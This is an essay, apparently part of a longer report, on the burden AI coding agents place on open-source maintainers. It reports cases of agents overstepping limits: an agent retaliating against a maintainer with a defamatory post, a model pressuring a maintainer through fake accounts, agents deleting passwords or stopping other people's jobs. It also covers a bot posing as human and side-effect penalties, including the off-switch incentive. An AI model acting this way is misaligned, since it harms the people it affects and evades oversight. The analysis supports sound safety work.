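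The researchers then built a prototype that put the bots in a separate tab, with a summary table showing the latest message from each. Newcomers saw one item at a time, with a short explanation and a link to the project's contribution guide. Of the 15 participants who came back to try it, 14 said they would use it and 13 preferred it to GitHub's existing page. However, ten wanted markers in the main conversation showing where a bot had commented, because the separate tab made it hard to tell what had triggered the bot. The participants were also judging a design based on their own group's ideas, and nobody had used it for real work.

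Ribeiro, Nascimento and colleagues (2022), in *Together or Apart?*, built a working version called FunnelBot. It stops other bots from commenting directly and puts their messages in one comment, sorted into groups that readers can open. The researchers tested it on 25 students, 19 of whom had never dealt with a bot, using copies of two pull requests from a real project. Thirteen students first saw separate comments from five bots, twelve first saw FunnelBot's combined comment, and then the two groups switched.

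After the first round, FunnelBot had no clear advantage. Both groups mostly found the information useful and easy to understand. They clearly differed on only one question, where the separate comments did better. Ten of the 13 students who saw those comments disagreed that the information was unnecessary, compared with five of the 12 who saw FunnelBot. With so few students and several questions, that difference could be due to chance.

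After seeing both versions, 17 of the 25 students said FunnelBot made information quicker to find, though they may have guessed which version the researchers had built. Ribeiro and colleagues also say that some students who liked the separate comments had misunderstood them. That would be a better argument for FunnelBot than the students' preferences, but the researchers give no figures. A mediator might help more in a project with 30 bots than in one with five, where it is probably easier to turn off the comments that nobody uses.

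### A comment rewritten

The following is an invented example of the kind of comment that developers complain about.

> 👋 Hi there! Thank you so much for your amazing contribution! I'm your friendly coverage assistant, and I'm here to help. I have carefully analysed your pull request and prepared a detailed report. Overall test coverage has changed from 95% to 94%. Below you will find a breakdown for all 41 files in the project, a chart of coverage over the past six months, and some general tips for writing great tests. Please consider improving your coverage. Keep up the good work!

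A contributor needs only a small part of this.

> **Test coverage: 94% (was 95%).** No test covers the new code for files without a header row. Add one to `test_reader.py`. [Full report]
>
> *Automated check, updated after each change.*

When the contributor adds the test, the bot edits the same comment instead of posting another.

> **Test coverage: 95% (unchanged).** Nothing to do. [Full report]
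>
> *Automated check, updated after each change.*

GitHub sends notifications for new comments but generally not for edits. If 40 people follow the discussion and the contributor updates the change five times, a bot that comments after each update causes 200 notifications, while one that edits its first comment causes 40. If test coverage hasn't fallen, a status mark is enough and the bot doesn't need to comment.

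However, people can miss an important edit. A bot should therefore post a new comment when somebody must act on new information, such as a security problem that appears after a reviewer has approved the change. Coding agents can use the same format for progress reports, but they should answer a reviewer's question where the reviewer asked it.

### Whether to say that an agent did the work

The example ends with a statement that the check is automated. Disclosure is uncontroversial for a coverage bot, but it matters more for an agent that could pass as a person. A reviewer may spend an hour explaining a project's design to a contributor who seems likely to stay, and has a right to know if that contributor is an agent. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers of AI-written changes also wanted to know where the code came from and who was responsible for it.

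Maintainers might close a pull request unread because it is labelled as automated, but merge a similar one whose sender didn't disclose the automation. Repairnator, a bot that wrote bug fixes, avoided this by using a fake human identity. *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (2018) defends the disguise by citing research in which engineers were less willing to accept contributions from bots than identical ones from people. The disguise made the test of the patches fairer, but it denied the maintainers who reviewed them the choice of whether to spend time on a bot's work.

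More recent survey data also suggest that a label makes acceptance less likely. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 146 reviewers were less willing to accept refactoring from an AI than from a person, and 21 were more willing. The split was much closer for added tests, with 81 less willing and 39 more willing. As with its other comparisons, the survey probably overstates both gaps. Most respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* also reported less initial trust in AI-written requests, but this adds little independent support because it seems to be the same survey, with the same number of respondents (239).

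The students who worked with the Refactoring-Bot told Wyrich and colleagues that it generally made no difference to them whether a request came from a bot or a person. But they had agreed to work with the bot, and few people would be as accepting of a stranger's agent.

A better test would randomly label identical changes in real projects and compare how many the maintainers merged. Until somebody does this, it seems safest to assume that disclosure lowers the chance of a merge, perhaps by a lot for changes that are hard to verify. This doesn't justify hiding the agent, because if maintainers would decline a change if they knew an agent wrote it, hiding this gets the change merged without their informed agreement. They will also trust the next contributor less if they find out.

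A useful disclosure also names someone who can answer questions, and it follows the format the project's policy requires. For example, "An AI agent wrote this fix. I have read it, tested it on my own files and will answer questions" gives a reviewer much more information than "AI-assisted".

An agent's replies to reviewers also have to show that it understands their comments. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* found that pull requests with more review activity were more likely to be merged if they came from people, but less likely if they came from agents. One explanation is that agents respond badly to feedback. Another is that many agent requests are merged immediately by the person who assigned the work, so the ones that get discussed are mostly those with problems. Operators can check their own agent by reading a sample of its replies to see whether each one addresses the reviewer's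 point.

### When a refused agent attacked a maintainer

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, describes what happened in February 2026 after he closed an agent's pull request. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts and has about 130 million downloads a month. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents with little supervision.

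The agent had sent a small speed improvement for an issue that, as Willison noted at the time, was labeled "Good first issue". Matplotlib keeps these issues for beginners, and it requires a person who understands each change. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than making the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it.

After he closed the pull request, the agent looked through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. It then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him by name of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It linked to the post in the pull request's discussion. It later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending pull requests to other projects.

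The maintainers eventually decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have merged the code whoever had sent it. The rejection might have been better received if Shambaugh had given that reason first, since it concerned the code and not the sender. But the maintainers only found that reason in later discussion, and keeping an exercise for learners was a good enough reason to reject the code.

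Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to the agent's post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. The site took the article down and admitted the error.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator says they told the agent to find bugs in scientific open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. They also told it to keep a blog and schedule its own checks for replies. When it reported a comment, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They say they did not order the attack or read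 it before it was published, and that they responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to be more professional. They left it running for six days after the attack.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of these lines were added.

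Nobody has been able to verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have, but only its actions on GitHub left a public record. Even by the operator's own account, they gave the agent a vague task and a public blog, and told it not to check with them. Requiring the operator to approve each post would probably have prevented the attack, unless the operator wanted it.

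The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a model under test that used fake accounts to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the case doesn't show how likely such behavior is in ordinary use.

In both cases, an agent pressured a particular person to reverse a decision. This differs from ordinary noise, such as a coverage bot posting too many comments or making them too long, because a project can change that bot's settings. A single message from these agents can do harm, and muting the agent doesn't help when its post is public. Better code wouldn't make up for that harm, so agents should be unable to act this way, and it makes no sense to count such conduct as a few more minutes of handling time.

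### Filters that catch newcomers

MJ Rathbun's profile presented it as an AI, but Shambaugh had no way to find out who ran it. Maintainers who can't identify who runs an account may start to filter contributions by what they can see, such as the account's age or how many of its changes have been merged. According to Danjou in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, the Ghostty terminal project permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code and adds their names to a list it shares with other projects.

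Filtering by sender saves maintainers time because it takes effect before anyone reads the code. Danjou cites a maintainer's estimate that one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. If that is right and each takes ten minutes to handle, maintainers spend an average of 100 minutes to find one legitimate request. With a filter, they also don't have to prove that a change is bad or that an AI wrote it.

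But a human newcomer also has no record in the project, and often has a new account. If a project accepts requests only from people who have already had one merged, nobody new can qualify. Newcomers are at a disadvantage even without a formal filter. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of whether a request would be merged.

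Filters on account age are also easy to evade, since anyone can create accounts now and use them next year. The person who sent Neil three typo fixes to put on their CV had an account already in use by 2018. An honest beginner is less likely to have an old account.

The alternative is to decline requests for reasons that anyone can check, such as a bug that doesn't occur, a test that passes without the fix, or changes to unrelated files. A newcomer can correct these problems and try again, but can't change the age of their account. CI can also catch some of these problems before a maintainer looks. However, agents can produce any number of tests and explanations, and somebody still has to judge whether they are any good. Some good reasons for declining a request also aren't visible in the code. For example, a perfect fix from an agent for Matplotlib's beginners' issue would still have taken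 the exercise away from beginners.

As a reasonable compromise, maintainers can use a sender's history to set how many requests the sender may have open and how soon somebody reads them, and decline individual requests for reasons the sender can check. They can then use GitHub's bypass list to exempt a newcomer from the limit after one or two good contributions. For issues meant for learners, they can ask who will learn from the work.

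### Rules for an agent after a refusal

The sending rule already cuts an agent's budget after a refusal and stops it from sending that project anything more unless someone there asks. The rules below cover the rest of the agent's conduct. They are based on the cases above, and nobody has tested them.

1. The agent stops posting in the project, cancels any scheduled checks that could make it reply, and passes the maintainer's reasons to the person who runs it.
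2. It doesn't reopen the request, resubmit the change, switch to another account or approach a different maintainer. This applies even if the maintainer gave no reason.
3. Only the responsible person may reply. One short message is reasonable to answer a question or correct a clear mistake, such as closing the request as a duplicate of an unrelated one. If the project doesn't accept agents' work, there is nothing to correct.
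4. The agent doesn't research the maintainer or publish anything about them. The operator should enforce this by not giving it a login for a blog, social media or email, because an instruction alone may not hold.
5. If the operator thinks a project's policy is unfair, they can say so under their own name where the project discusses its rules, without singling out the maintainer who applied it.
6. The fix can stay in the agent's fork, where anyone who needs it can use it.
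7. If the agent breaks any of these rules, the operator switches it off straight away and apologises in person. They ask the people affected whether to remove the posts or keep them as a record, since Shambaugh wanted GitHub to preserve the agent's account. The agent stays off until the operator has found out what went wrong and removed the instruction or access that made it possible.

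## Counting maintainers' attention as a side effect

Budgets, scope limits and rules of conduct restrict an agent from outside. AI safety researchers have also tried to restrain agents by subtracting a penalty for side effects from the agent's objective, the score it tries to maximise. Whether such a penalty would help maintainers depends on what it measures. If it counts only changes to the code, it leaves out the time someone spends reviewing a contribution that is then rejected.

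### A vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but can't list everything else the robot might damage. An agent rewarded only for merged fixes has the same kind of objective, because its reward doesn't fall when a maintainer spends an evening on its failures.

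Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the agent an impact budget. The designer then has to decide what to compare the environment with. A robot that compares the room with how it looked at the start will resist every change, including those that people make. It could instead compare the room with what would have happened if it had stayed passive, but passivity can be hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do damage.

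Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two choices, the baseline for comparison and the measure of how far the agent has moved away from it. At each step the agent receives:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The weight β sets how much side effects count. With a suitable weight, the robot walks around the vase, because the detour takes little time. An agent told to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because it can't earn the much larger task reward any other way.

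Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to possible states of the environment:

deviation = (1 ÷ N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state s. R(x, s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and usually between the two if getting there takes many steps. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability count.

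If the robot can be on the left or right of the room and the vase can be whole or broken, there are four possible states. Ignoring the number of steps, a robot that has done nothing can still reach all four. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only two, so the deviation is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. It gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred, so a robot that had broken one had no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

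Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Attainable utility is the reward an agent could still earn if it switched to some other goal. The designer supplies a set of these auxiliary goals, and the agent pays for changing its ability to pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

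s is the current state, a is the action being considered and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i by taking action a now and pursuing that goal as well as possible afterwards. R, which stood for reachability earlier, is now the reward for the actual task, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The scale, usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward.

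For example, suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 8 if the agent does nothing, and 7 and 9 if it takes an action. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 18. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the action reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 4/18, or about 0.15, when completing the task earns 1. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch can better pursue nearly any goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not count this gain.

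### Compared with doing nothing

Krakovna and colleagues used small simulated worlds to show how a poor baseline causes new problems. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent whose baseline is the world's starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because the person would otherwise eat it and change the world irreversibly. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. If its baseline is a world in which it never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the agent saves the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

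Both teams used a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for each change and has no reason to undo it later. But comparing single moments can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, so the penalty has to compare the later effects of acting and of doing nothing. Similarly, opening a pull request has little effect until a maintainer reads it, perhaps weeks later.

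In Turner and colleagues' experiments, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to make an agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. Their simplest version failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. The experiments used grids of a few squares, where the agent could see everything. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that such measures are hard to apply to advanced agents, which work in places that nobody can observe completely.

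*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents. It replaces the goal values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and penalises actions that they score very differently from a cautious default. The penalty's weight rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one. On a modified set of programming tasks, weak overseers kept a deliberately misaligned agent's violations close to a chosen rate. This shows that such a penalty can work outside a grid, but it would help maintainers only if an overseer scored the demands on their time.

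### Why a rejected pull request scores zero

Suppose an agent opens a pull request, and a maintainer spends ten minutes on it and then closes it. The project's code is the same as if the agent had done nothing. Every later version of the code is as reachable as before, so relative reachability gives a deviation of 0. If the auxiliary goals also concern the code, such as making it faster or removing a dependency, the agent can pursue each of them as well as before, so the penalty based on those goals is also 0.

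A merged fix changes the code, so a penalty measured only on the repository can count useful contributions against an agent while ignoring useless ones that are never merged.

Adding the maintainer's time to the description of the world only partly helps. Relative reachability averages over every possible state, so one lost evening would add little to the penalty. Attainable utility, as Turner and colleagues defined it, concerns what the agent itself can still achieve, and a maintainer's lost evening usually doesn't reduce that.

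Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, made other people's prospects part of the agent's reward. When their agent finishes its work and leaves the world in state s′, it receives:

reward = α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here r is the agent's own reward for the last step. Each V is a guess about how well somebody else can do from a given state, P(V) is the probability that the guess is right, and γ discounts later rewards. The caring coefficients, α₁ and α₂, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count, respectively. The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ is 0 and ignores its own task if α₁ is 0.

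If a maintainer has 60 free minutes, V starts at 60. A request that takes ten minutes lowers V to 50 if it is rejected, but raises V from 60 to 65 if it is merged and saves fifteen minutes. With γ and α₂ at 1, a request with merge probability p changes the agent's reward by 15p − 10 on average, so the break-even merge rate is two thirds, as in the earlier calculation.

A second version avoids negative change by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and the starting value. The agent still loses ten points for the rejected request, but it earns no bonus for helping the maintainer with the merged one. This seems better for an uninvited agent, because a bonus would give it a reason to help people who never asked. But Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could still do harm and then do just enough good to make up for it.

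They also considered agents that work at the same time. In their example, one agent takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for its whole shift, even after it has finished with it, so the others can't do their jobs. If the agent shares in the others' rewards while it works, it has a reason to return the tool. Similarly, an agent that closes its own outdated pull requests frees space in the review queue for other contributions.

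These experiments also used a grid and assumed that everyone else follows a fixed policy, but maintainers stop reading after enough bad requests.

### Charging for review minutes

A usable version of this idea doesn't need a model of everything maintainers care about. It can charge the agent for the review time it expects to use. In the following invented example, one point is worth one minute of a maintainer's time, and each merged fix is worth 30 points to the project and its users. The agent sends a fix only if this is positive:

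expected gain = 30 × merge probability − charge per minute × review minutes

The agent has ten candidate fixes, and the last three columns give the expected gain in points.

| Fix | Merge probability | Review minutes | Charge of 1 | Charge of 2 | Charge of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 4 | 24.5 | 20.5 | 16.5 |
| B | 90% | 10 | 17 | 7 | −3 |
| C | 80% | 5 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| D | 75% | 20 | 2.5 | −17.5 | −37.5 |
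| E | 65% | 8 | 11.5 | 3.5 | −4.5 |
| F | 50% | 10 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| G | 40% | 15 | −3 | −18 | −33 |
| H | 30% | 5 | 4 | −1 | −6 |
| I | 20% | 10 | −4 | −14 | −24 |
| J | 5% | 10 | −8.5 | −18.5 | −28.5 |

With no penalty for review time, the agent sends all ten, including J, which maintainers will almost certainly reject. With a penalty of one point per minute, it drops G, I and J. Together those three would have taken 35 minutes to review and produced 0.65 merges on average. H is less likely to be merged than G, but the agent still sends it because H takes only five minutes to review.

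| Charge per minute | Fixes sent | Expected merges | Review minutes | Minutes per merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 97 | 18 |
| 1 | 7 | 4.9 | 62 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 27 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 9 | 5 |

A penalty of one point a minute covers only the reviewer's own time. When the queue is long, each review also delays everyone behind it, so the penalty should be higher. At two points a minute, the agent sends A, B, C and E. It holds back D, which has a better chance than E but would take a reviewer 20 minutes.

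The charge can adjust automatically as the queue grows or shrinks, much as Overman and Bayati's penalty adjusts to outcomes. One possible rule is to raise the charge each week by 0.1 for every contribution the queue has gained since the week before, or lower it by 0.1 for every one it has lost, with a minimum of 1. If 30 contributions arrive each week and maintainers decide on 24, the charge rises from 1 to 2.2 in two weeks and to 3.4 in four. The number of open pull requests is public, so an operator can apply this rule without asking the project for anything.

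Unlike the budget in the sending rule, the charge also helps an agent choose which contributions to send. An operator could use both.

### Where the charge can fail

The calculation is reliable only if the agent's estimates are accurate. An agent that gives every fix a 95% chance of being merged will send all ten at a charge of one point. The operator should therefore compare predicted merges with actual ones and correct the predictions before the next batch.

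The minutes maintainers spend are also hard to observe, since GitHub doesn't record how long anyone spends reading. If an operator uses comments as a substitute, a maintainer who reads for 20 minutes and closes the pull request without commenting appears to have done no work. The agent could then learn to prefer projects that rarely reply. It would be safer to count every submission as a fixed amount of time, about ten minutes, and to raise this for projects where someone has timed reviews and found that they take longer.

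A comparison with doing nothing can also miss harm that many agents cause together, as in the tragedy of the commons. Suppose maintainers stop reading strangers' requests after about a hundred bad ones. Removing any one request would have made almost no difference, so each agent's penalty for the lost trust is close to zero. One remedy is to penalize each agent for an equal share of the total damage, but someone would have to estimate the damage and count the agents.

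A strong penalty can suppress urgent work. Turner and colleagues' agent never completed its task when λ was above 1, because finishing ended its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal. Suppose a security report has a 20% chance of being right and takes an hour to check. If a correct report earns the same 30 points as any other fix, the agent expects to lose 54 points at the lowest charge and doesn't send it. If the report concerns a severe flaw worth 3,000 points, the expected gain is 540 points at the lowest charge and 420 at the highest charge in the table. A realistic value for severe flaws therefore matters more than a low charge. But an agent that can set this value itself can justify sending anything, so a person should confirm the flaw first.

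The agent may also move work to places where nobody measures it. If the operator penalizes only pull request reviews, the agent could open an issue that describes the fix and leave the maintainers to write the code. It could also use email or a chat channel, or send changes that are quick to review but hard to maintain later. The operator can penalize every message the agent sends, but can't foresee every way it might shift work to maintainers.

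If an agent is scored on the sum of everyone's gains and losses, it can take an hour from one maintainer because users elsewhere save two. To address this, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed giving each person a separate coefficient, or scoring the agent by how the worst-off person fares.

### When several agents share a queue

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when agents working for different people need the same limited resource. In one of its four settings, four users each want a faulty pull request fixed and merged before a release deadline. They share one or two CI machines, so there isn't time to merge everything. The agents can communicate through comments on the pull requests.

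Separate agents achieved 81% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 78% with Claude Sonnet 5. A single coordinator working for all four users achieved 92% and 93%, respectively. The separate agents fixed code reasonably well but rarely merged the most valuable changes first. They merged the more valuable request first in 19 to 49% of pairs of merged requests, compared with 97 to 100% for the coordinator.

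The teams reached 97% when the researchers gave every agent the release manager's list of priorities and a lead agent announced at the start that the last request would miss the release. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead. These results come from only three scenarios, with five runs of each for the version with the lead, but they suggest that a project could get more from several agents by publishing which problems it wants solved first.

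In another setting, researchers' agents shared a budget for computing jobs. As the teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so judging agents by the group's total output can reward them for interfering with others' jobs.

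Open-source projects are in some ways harder than the merge queue, where every user already had a legitimate request and the agents only had to agree on an order. Agents working for strangers also have to decide whether to send anything, and they have no coordinator and often don't know about each other.

### Penalties, fixed limits and written norms

There is more direct evidence for fixed limits than for penalties. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent products 500 harmless tasks and counted the runs in which an agent did something outside its permission. One task was to tidy a folder that contained the only copy of some production passwords, and three of the four products deleted the passwords. Agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in the three products that let them proceed freely, depending on the product and model. The rates were 0.2% to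 4.5% in OpenHands, which makes the agent ask before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the product it ran in.

Asking the user questions also has drawbacks. Qu and colleagues' count doesn't include whether the agent finished the task, so an agent that often stopped to ask might look safer partly because it did less. The user also has to answer the questions, though at least that work falls to the person who wanted the help.

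Written instructions worked well when they were specific. Removing a short statement of what the user had permitted raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1% on matched tasks. A general instruction was less effective. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on office tasks. All had been told to ask if a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks the model acted without asking.

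AI developers' published norms are even more general. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of them bear on maintainers, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes them. Harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, which presumably include a project's contribution rules.

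The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* aimed to prevent "serious harm to users or others", and wasting ten minutes of a maintainer's time is hardly serious harm. OpenAI came closer to the problem in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains an earlier version. There, it expected agents to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. An unrequested but correct fix for an overworked project is a difficult case. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

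In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document, which Anthropic uses in training, directly shapes Claude's behavior. Anthropic's summary lists three kinds of principal whom Claude should help: Anthropic itself, businesses that build on Claude, and end users. A maintainer who receives an uninvited pull request is usually none of these, so Claude has to consider the maintainer's interests through its other values, which the constitution requires it to weigh against helpfulness.

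Norms like these can cover situations that nobody foresaw, such as an agent researching a maintainer who had rejected its code, but they don't specify how many review minutes a spelling correction is worth. A charge can do that, though only for what it measures. A fixed limit still works when the agent's judgment or estimates are wrong. For an agent that contributes to strangers' projects, it makes sense to start with fixed limits, add a specific statement of what the agent may do, and use a charge to choose among the contributions that both allow.

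### A test that counts burden as well as success

Several benchmarks measure what agents do beyond their task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes a harmless task but causes damage along the way. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that on some system tasks, coding agents appeared to do the job but also created unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs.

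*Task Success Is Not Enough* is the best model for a test of contributions because it scores success and side effects separately. Each task has a list of changes the user has authorised, and any other change counts as collateral damage. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of successful ones. The second figure is inflated because ambiguous tasks had no goal to meet and so counted as successes automatically. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs caused collateral damage.

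None of them measures how much time an agent's work takes from the people who receive it. A test that did could give the agent a copy of a real project with ten reported problems and ask it to help. Maintainers would want some of the problems fixed, but somebody would already be working on one, and another would be reserved for beginners. Paid reviewers would handle whatever the agent sent, without knowing which agent had sent it, and the test would record how long they spent. Testing on a live project instead would take up volunteers' time.

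| What to record | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Changes the reviewers accept and that pass hidden tests | Task success |
| Review minutes, including those for rejected changes | Attention |
| Messages and mentions, multiplied by the people notified | Interruptions |
| CI minutes, and delays to other people's tests | Machine time |
| Issues, emails and other requests for work | Burden moved elsewhere |
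| Anything the agent does after a refusal | Conduct |

The results should be reported separately, since a single score would hide how the agent earned it. An agent that sends nothing causes no burden but also achieves nothing. In the example with ten fixes, the agent that sent all ten would rank first if only merges counted, with 5.5. If each review minute subtracts one point, the agent that sent seven does best, with a net score of 83.5 compared with 68 for the agent that sent all ten. At two points a minute, the agent that sent four does best, with 45, and the one that sent all ten scores −29.

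The test should run with both a short and a long review queue, to see whether the agent holds back when reviewers are busy. It should also run with a single agent and with ten agents working for different users. One project should contain a severe security flaw, so that an agent can't pass by staying silent about everything.

The instruction shouldn't spell out the limits, because Qu and colleagues found that when it does, agents follow the text instead of working out what they may do. The limits belong in the contribution guide and the discussions, where a careful contributor would look.

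The test should also score what agents do rather than what they say about it. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for signs of considerate behavior, such as attention to other people, in 120 agent runs and found that the actions agents proposed didn't always match the assessments they gave when asked.

The main obstacle is the price of human review. Reviewing thirty runs in which an agent sent all ten fixes would take about 48 hours of paid work. AI reviewers could screen the results more cheaply, but only timed human reviews would show whether the AI reviewers' estimates matched the work people had to do.
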